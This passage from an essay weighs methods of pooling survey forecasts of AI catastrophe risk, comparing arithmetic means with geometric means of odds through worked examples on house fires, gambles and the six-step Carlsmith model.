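People may find it hard to give confident answers to six questions. Some may answer 50% to each, perhaps because anything else feels overconfident, and those answers imply a 1.6% risk, which happens to match the essay's headline figure. Answering 90% to each would imply 53%. Others may have thought of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, and included them only when asked directly about the overall risk.

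The way a survey lists the steps can also bias the result. Carlsmith's model lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. A survey could instead list six safeguards that must all work for humanity to be safe. Someone who gave each safeguard a 50% chance of working would imply a 98.4% risk of catastrophe. If everyone leans towards 50%, the first list makes the risk look small and the second makes it look large. Neither mean can correct this bias, because the respondents share it.

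### Possible worlds

Bates recommends looking at the whole range of simulated forecasts rather than relying on the 1.6% alone. On this reading, the range describes different worlds we might be living in. We are more likely than not in one where the risk is below 3%, but there is a small chance we are in one where it is terrifying. Funders should then spend more on finding out which world we are in, and prepare a plan for each.

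The model for this re-analysis was the 2018 paper on aliens. If God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the expected number is 5 billion, which hides the 50% chance of there being none. But as Ted Sanders points out in the replies to Schukraft, the expected number of civilisations and the probability of there being none are different quantities. Respondents to the AI survey gave probabilities from the start. If a coin toss puts us in a world with either a 3% risk or a 33% risk, our risk before we see the coin is the average, 18%.

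An example about house fires, adapted from one in the discussion of the essay, shows why. Suppose a careless electrician wired 180 of the 1,000 houses in a town. Each of those houses has a 50% chance of a fire this year, and each of the other 820 has a 1% chance. The town should expect 90 fires in the badly wired houses and about 8 in the rest, or 98 in total. The arithmetic mean of the risks is 9.8%, which is the figure an insurer needs. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%, and an insurer who used that figure would expect only 23 fires and charge too little to cover the claims.

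Learning who wired a particular house would still be very useful, because the owner of a badly wired one should replace the wiring and everyone else can stop worrying. So the recommendation to investigate which world we are in still holds, even though the geometric mean is wrong for an owner who doesn't yet know. In the replies to Schukraft, Zach Stein-Perlman calls the geometric mean an irrelevant statistic here and says the headline figure should have been 9.7%.

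The simulated forecasts also may not describe possible worlds at all. One person may answer 50% for a step because they think it is a toss-up whatever we learn, while another may answer 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. Only the second person thinks two very different kinds of world are possible, but both give the same answer. The range of answers shows how much people disagree, and we can't assume that the worlds they consider possible vary in the same way.

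Some of the apparently safe worlds are dangerous. The third step is the probability that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. People who expect someone to do so give a low answer, which lowers their estimate of the risk from *out-of-control* AI. The pooled answer is 62.5%, which leaves a 37.5% chance of such an attempt. Bates acknowledges that AI could kill most people in this case too, so a funder can't treat the share of forecasts below 3% as the chance that AI is harmless.

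### The defence of the geometric mean

Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds in the replies to Schukraft. Sevilla thought the essay's main fault was treating the steps as independent, and that it should have used the geometric mean of odds to pool each person's total probability of catastrophe. Sanders came to agree that assuming independence was the greater error.

Sevilla argues that a single high answer can dominate the arithmetic mean, as the 20% did in the panel of five. In a panel of ten, the mean can't fall below a tenth of any one person's answer, whatever the other nine know.

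The geometric mean has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to zeros. Sevilla answers that we can ignore people who give exactly 0%, because they aren't taking the question seriously, or limit extreme answers to the 5th and 95th percentiles. That doesn't settle what to do with very small answers that people mean sincerely, and leaving out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers raised the survey's result more than fourfold.

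Sevilla also argues that the geometric mean of odds has been more accurate on past questions, and that we'd need a clear reason to treat AI differently. The Metaculus results support using it for ordinary forecasts, but those tests pooled people's direct answers to whole questions. They didn't multiply probabilities for six steps taken from different people, so the accuracy record isn't evidence for the 1.6% estimate.

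If we follow the tested procedure as closely as possible, we should pool the direct answers to the question about catastrophe. Their geometric mean of odds is 23.2%, more than twice the critics' 9.7%. Someone could still prefer the 2.3% that comes from multiplying each person's own probabilities for the steps, if they think breaking the question down made people reason more carefully. They would need evidence that it did, which the accuracy tests don't provide.

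### A prize of 500 or a sure 10

Another critic of the geometric mean proposed judging pooling rules by the decisions they lead to. In one example, you can choose between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with some unknown probability and otherwise nothing. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth taking if the probability is above 2%.

| Pooling rule | Probability | Expected value of the gamble | Better choice |
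|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | 25.25 | Gamble |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | 5.2 | Sure 10 |

If the sceptical expert says 0.0000001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%. Someone using the geometric mean would refuse the gamble even if the prize were 500,000. The critic finds this absurd, because an expert who may well be right still gives a 10% chance of winning. A defender replied that two calibrated experts would hardly ever disagree by so much, unless one of them had seen the answer or something had gone badly wrong.

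Which choice is better depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose one of them is exactly right and we have no idea which, as in the model behind *Average probabilities, not log odds*. If we faced 1,000 such gambles with our original two experts, the true chance would be 10% in about 500 of them and 0.1% in the rest. We'd expect 50 wins from the first group and half a win from the second, for a total payout of 25,250. Taking the sure 10 every time would bring 10,000. Under this assumption, the arithmetic mean is correct and the gamble is much better.

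Alternatively, both experts may be estimating the same probability with random error. If the errors are symmetric in log odds, the geometric mean of odds is the natural estimate. The expert at 10% is then probably too high and the expert at 0.1% probably too low, so neither number should be treated as a possible value of the true probability.

Even then, two experts are too few for us to base the decision on the geometric mean. Two answers this far apart suggest very large errors, so the true probability could easily be well above or well below 1%. If we start with no view about the log odds and estimate the size of the errors from the gap between the two answers, the probability averages about 6% over the remaining possibilities, and the gamble is again the better choice. With fifty forecasters whose answers scatter just as widely around the same centre, most of that doubt disappears. The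 average falls to about 1.2%, and we should take the sure 10.

So the geometric mean is right for this decision when the disagreement is noise and the panel is large enough to average most of it out. Prior knowledge could also lower the two-expert figure. For example, if gambles of this kind almost never succeed, we should give less weight to the possibility that the true chance is 10%.

The arithmetic mean can also go wrong when one expert is right, if we apply it too early. Suppose the same two numbers, 10% and 0.1%, are the experts' estimates of the yearly chance that an institution fails. Over 50 years, a 10% yearly risk gives a 99.5% chance of failure, and a 0.1% yearly risk gives 4.9%. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the chance of failure within 50 years is the average of these, 52%. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 5.05% a year, or 92.5% over 50 years. As with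 the six steps, we have to work out what each person's view implies before pooling.

For the AI survey, this means keeping each person's six answers together. If the respondents hold rival views of AI and one of those views is right, their step answers give 17.3%. If they share one underlying view and differ only by symmetric random error, the same answers give about 2.3%, and 42 people are enough to make the average reasonably stable. Neither assumption gives 1.6%, and 9.7% requires the further assumption that being right about one step doesn't make a person more likely to be right about the next.

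The correlation between each person's answers makes purely random error a less plausible explanation for the spread, because independent errors wouldn't push a person's answers in the same direction. But people who give high probabilities at every step don't necessarily understand AI better than the sceptics. They may just be more pessimistic. Asking everyone again a few months later, with the steps reworded, would show how much of the spread is temporary error. It wouldn't separate insight from a stable temperament, since both would persist.
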